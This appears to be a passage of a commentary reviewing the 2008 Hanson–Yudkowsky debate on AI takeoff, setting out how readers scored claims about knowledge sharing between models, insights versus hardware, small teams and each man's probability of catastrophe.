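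One reader thought the whole audit gave Hanson credit for a view he would have rejected. The reader argued that Hanson liked Cyc because he expected intelligence to require custom engineering for each skill, so he should have predicted that simply training bigger networks would fail. Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark supports this. But in 2011 he had also cited the success of massive data over elegant theories, so he had left more room for modern methods than the reader allowed. The audit quotes the remark about data but not the one about fantasy, and a score based on either alone would be misleading.

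### Translating claims from 2008

Much of the disagreement between scorers comes from how they translate the debate into present-day terms. The table shows two reasonable readings of each of five phrases.

| Phrase | Reading that favours Hanson | Reading that favours Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AIs trading what they have learned | Developers adapt one another's finished models | Two separately trained models can't easily combine their knowledge |
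| Content | Models learn from a vast stock of human writing | Nobody has to enter facts by hand |
| A few deep insights | Engineers make hundreds of small improvements | Most leading models use one fairly simple design |
| Algorithms against hardware | Training a leading model takes enormous computing power | A smaller trained model can run on a laptop |
| A small group | Leading projects cost billions of dollars | A handful of people may have built GPT-2 |

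On every point, Hanson wins if the scorer accepts the middle column, and Yudkowsky wins if the scorer accepts the last. Each entry is close to something a commenter argued.

Readers disagreed most sharply about the first row. 1a3orn sided with Hanson, noting that developers routinely take a network trained for one purpose and use it for another, and can even combine two image generators by averaging the numbers inside them. One reader was "very surprised" by this verdict and thought that exchanging knowledge between two language models was close to impossible. Another replied that averaging had worked for language models too. The first reader answered that it works only if the models began as copies of the same model and shared their early training, which is not true of most models.

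Separately trained language models do have roughly the problem in Yudkowsky's example of two AIs and an apple, so his description of the obstacle was fairly good. But he used it to argue that gains would stay inside one project, and it has done less to stop them spreading than he expected. Developers can avoid transferring individual concepts by copying a whole model, or by training their own on text another model produces, as hobbyists did with GPT-4.

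We can check the other rows the same way, by asking why the original argument needed each claim. Yudkowsky needed algorithms to matter more than hardware so that an AI could improve quickly without first getting more computers. As 1a3orn pointed out, a model that runs on a laptop but can't learn anything new there gives him little support. He also needed deep insights to be few and powerful so that one team could find them and leave everyone else behind. The transformer was a powerful and fairly simple idea, which fits the first part of that claim, but its inventors published it and rivals adopted it.

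This check doesn't remove every ambiguity. When a reader objected that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in scale, 1a3orn listed several things that "a few insights" might mean: that progress comes in large steps, that a few people make it, that the finished design is elegant, or that researchers can recognise a major advance as they make it. The evidence seemed to favour Hanson on whether a few people make the progress and Yudkowsky on whether the design is elegant, and it was hard to say on the others. Another reader compared this kind of writing to astrology, where the skill lies in writing sentences that later readers will take for correct predictions.

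Readers have also misread one another's scores. In 2025 the researcher Steven Byrnes reported that Christiano considered Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry to have failed. A commenter disagreed and quoted Christiano's sentence, which mentioned Yudkowsky "incorrectly predicting" that physicists would be wrong about the Higgs boson, "and expressing the view" about small groups. The commenter took "incorrectly" to apply only to the physics. Christiano's exchange with habryka supports that reading, because he wrote there that the prediction about small groups was not yet settled, though he thought it was clear which way things were going.

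The two men's probabilities of disaster have caused similar confusion. The audit put Hanson's below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. One commenter replied that Hanson had given about a 30% chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI, and others pointed out that the two men mean different things by "doom". Hanson might count a future in which AIs replace people and settle the galaxy as a success, while Yudkowsky might count it as a catastrophe. Hanson's 2008 figure of below 1% was for a sudden takeover by one AI, a much narrower event than human extinction.

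The host of a later debate with Hanson hoped to produce the authoritative sequel to the 2008 debate, and prepared by arguing Hanson's side in an ideological Turing test. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, the host wrote that this had not been enough to anticipate Hanson's real answers. Most guests had a compact position that he could reconstruct, but Hanson's rested on a large network of connected beliefs, and a question about one of them usually led to a study or another belief that supported it.
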